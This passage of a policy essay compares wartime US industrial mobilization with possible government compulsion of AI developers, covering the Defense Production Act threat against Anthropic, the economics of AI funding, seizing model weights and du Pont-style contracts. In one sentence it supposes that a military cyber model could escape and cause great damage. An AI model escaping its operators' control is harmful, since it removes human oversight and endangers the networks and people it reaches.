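The legal strength of the threat depended on what Hegseth wanted:

- *Claude without the contract restrictions.* The government could say that it wanted the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set the terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the Act slightly favors the government.
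- *A retrained Claude without its built-in safeguards.* This looks much more like a new product, and the rules normally let a company reject orders for things it does not supply. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts treat training choices as a form of expression.

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to respond to emergencies and protect national security. They were right about its purpose, but its wording does not limit the president to emergencies. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would limit Title I of the act to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

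Lawfare reported that on the day of the deadline, the administration apparently dropped the threat and instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, giving the military six months to stop using its services. The two measures contradicted each other, as Rozenshtein had pointed out, because the military should not have wanted to get rid of Claude if it was essential to national defense. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company posed no credible threat.

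Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat changed the company's behavior. Hayes makes a similar point about German officials, whose occasional expropriations made other companies easier to persuade. Most of Anthropic's competitors had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, though they may simply have minded the terms less. Anthropic refused publicly, sued the government and won a ruling, which no German company could have done in 1938.

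### Who pays and who buys

In 1940 the government had to pay for most of the largest war plants because companies and banks would not take the risk. Private investors are now paying for AI. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion after a record funding round, while the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for all its planned work under the Defense Production Act in fiscal 2027, mostly for items such as chemicals, minerals and munitions. A valuation does not measure spending on computers, but the comparison shows why a government loan would matter less to an AI company than it did to a wartime aircraft maker.

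This weakens the government's bargaining position and makes the aircraft industry the wrong precedent. Curtiss-Wright feared that its engine plant would be useless in peacetime, whereas an AI company expects to sell to businesses and consumers for years. An AI company is more like the wartime steel companies, which paid for most of their own expansion and kept the plants.

Private money could run out, though. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that AI differs from the Manhattan Project because greed, junk bonds and elaborate financing are driving it. If the financing collapsed, companies might need the government after all, and it could buy large stakes in them cheaply. The German state came to own most of two big banks in roughly this way during the Depression. But Tooze also repeats a colleague's observation that stopping the Manhattan Project in 1942 would not have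 crashed the stock market. Officials who fear a crash would find it hard to stop or punish the AI companies, so the owners have some protection that du Pont lacked.

The military is also a minor customer for AI. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion during the standoff, nearly 2,000 times the size of its Pentagon contract. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, but a carmaker in 1942 depended on military orders because Washington had ended civilian car production.

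However, the government made itself the main customer in 1942, partly by closing the civilian market, and it could try something similar again. If officials blocked the public release of a powerful model but let the military use it, the developer would depend on the military for much of its income from that model. The government would then face pressure to pay for development itself, since investors would be less willing to finance models that the public could not buy. The June framework is very different from a wartime limitation order, but it concerns the same power to decide what a company may sell.

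### Where the know-how is

In 1942 the Army needed both university scientists, who understood plutonium and already worked under government contracts, and du Pont's engineers, who knew how to build large plants.

AI companies employ both the researchers who know how to train the best models and the engineers who run them on enormous numbers of computer chips. A government that wanted to build its own leading model would therefore depend on private companies even more than the Army did, and it could not easily get a second opinion like the one the University of Chicago gave on du Pont's work.

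Competition limits this dependence. Several companies have strong models, so the government can turn to another if one refuses. The Pentagon had leverage over Anthropic largely because competitors had agreed to its terms. The wartime government could also choose among suppliers when it bought shells, but in 1941 only Alcoa could produce enough aluminum. If one AI company pulled far ahead, the government would depend on it as it did on Alcoa.

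### Powers without a declared war

Congress last declared war in 1942, the statute behind most of the wartime plant seizures has expired, and the Supreme Court has since ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would therefore have a weaker legal case than Roosevelt had.

War also made cooperation easier to justify. Du Pont's directors could tell shareholders that the country might lose the war without plutonium. Some AI executives will believe a similar argument about a race with China, but others see no agreed emergency, and their customers, employees and investors may not either. Duncan's objection to using the war as a general model also applies, because the wartime economy had a single aim, while AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people with different aims.

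People who favor a government project can point out that some of the most useful wartime arrangements, including the Defense Plant Corporation and its early leases, date from before Pearl Harbor. This peacetime record supports government funding and contracts, but it offers much less support for compulsion, since two of the best-known seizures of 1941 had no clear basis in law.

### People and model weights

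A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computers can run the model. Weights are much easier to take than a steel mill because officials could copy them and leave the company's copy untouched.

The copy might not stay valuable for long, because companies keep releasing better models. Weights that the government took in January could be well behind the best by the following winter. To keep up, the government would need the people who train new models, and it could not seize them. They could resign, join a competitor or work without much enthusiasm. After the Army seized the aircraft parts maker Air Associates in 1941, production fell behind again within three months under new managers. AI researchers would be at least as hard to replace as the company's original managers.

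One good reply to this is that researchers need vast numbers of computers to do their best work. Another is that the data centers would still be there if researchers resigned or moved abroad. A government that controlled the computers could allocate them as the War Production Board allocated steel and copper, and could deprive a company of computing power without interfering with its model weights. The board's system of allocation seems to me the most promising wartime precedent for control over AI, because the board could influence thousands of companies without managing any of them.

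The other reply is that models may come to do more of the research themselves, which would reduce the government's need for the original staff. The Army never learned how to make a better lathe from a seized one, but a copy of a capable enough model might help a new team build the next model.

### A du Pont contract for an AI developer

Suppose the Defense Department wants a model that can find and repair weaknesses in military networks, and asks a leading developer to train it in a guarded government data center. Under the du Pont terms, the government would pay all costs, own the results and accept liability, while the company would receive a fee of one dollar and no patents.

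The fee would be the easiest part for a company to give up. On a $10 billion project, a 5 percent fee would be $500 million, or about 0.06 percent of OpenAI's valuation. A company that expected a future Congress to accuse it of profiteering might gladly forgo that, as du Pont did.

The developer would probably want protection from liability even more than du Pont did. A model that can repair networks can probably also attack them, and if it escaped, the damage could exceed anything the company could pay. But a company protected from lawsuits has less reason to be careful. Du Pont was careful anyway, partly to protect its reputation, but the Defense Department would be unwise to count on the developer to do the same. It could hire independent specialists to decide whether to approve each major step, though it would have to find some who did not work for a competitor.

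Ownership would be much harder to settle. Du Pont contributed engineers and gave up rights to inventions in a field where it did no business. An AI developer would probably start from its existing model, which is its main product, and could not sign that model over for a dollar. The Manhattan Project's contracts with other companies offer a better solution. The government could own the specialized version and use it for any military purpose, while the developer kept the original model and the right to use new methods commercially.

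The two sides would also have to agree on who decides how the military uses the model. Du Pont made plutonium and had no say over the bomb. If Anthropic insisted on its two restrictions and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose, generous payment would not resolve the disagreement. The Pentagon could sign with a more willing company if that company's model was good enough.

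A contract like this could work for a separate military model with little commercial value. It would be a poor way to take charge of a company's main research, because the developer would give up the business that funds everything else. The developer would also have to lend the project some of its best researchers while its competitors kept theirs.

### A Montgomery Ward seizure of an AI developer

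If the developer refused and the president ordered officials to take over the company, as Roosevelt did with Montgomery Ward, government lawyers would have to find a law that allowed it. The wartime seizure statute and the requisition power in the Defense Production Act have both expired. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to seize a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for "articles or materials" for the armed forces. The lawyers would have to persuade a judge that access to an AI model is an article or material. In 1945 judges disagreed about whether a department store engaged in "production," so the outcome would be hard to predict.

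The company would sue immediately. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes issue a temporary restraining order within days, and the Supreme Court ruled in the steel companies' case in less than two months.

If the courts upheld the seizure, officials would need the weights, the software, the passwords and access to the data centers, some of which might belong to other companies. An AI executive could keep giving orders by telephone, as Sewell Avery did, and the Army might again have to dismiss uncooperative managers.

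Avery's employees wanted the government to enforce their union contract, but an AI company's employees might side with their employer, especially in a dispute over autonomous weapons. Officials could ask a competitor to operate the models, as the Murray Company operated the S. A. Woods plants. But that would give a rival the company's most valuable secrets, and returning the property afterward would not undo the damage.

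The government would also have to pay for seizing a company. If a court valued the temporary use of a $380 billion company at 5 percent of its worth a year, a ten-month seizure, as long as the Army's at Montgomery Ward, would cost almost $16 billion. That is about 80 times the Pentagon contract at the center of the Anthropic dispute. Courts might choose a different method, and the company's value could collapse as soon as the government seized it, which would make the compensation harder to calculate.

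All this effort might get the military an existing model without restrictions, but it would be much less likely to produce the next model, because the government would need willing researchers to build it.

Seizure could be more effective if the government wanted to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, because stopping work does not require skilled and cooperative staff. Even then, officials would have to secure every copy of the weights and keep competitors from doing the same work. The limitation order is a better wartime precedent for stopping work. In 1942 the government used limitation orders to end civilian car production across the industry without taking over any car company. Inspectors could easily see whether a factory was still making cars, but they would have a harder time telling what a data center was being used for.
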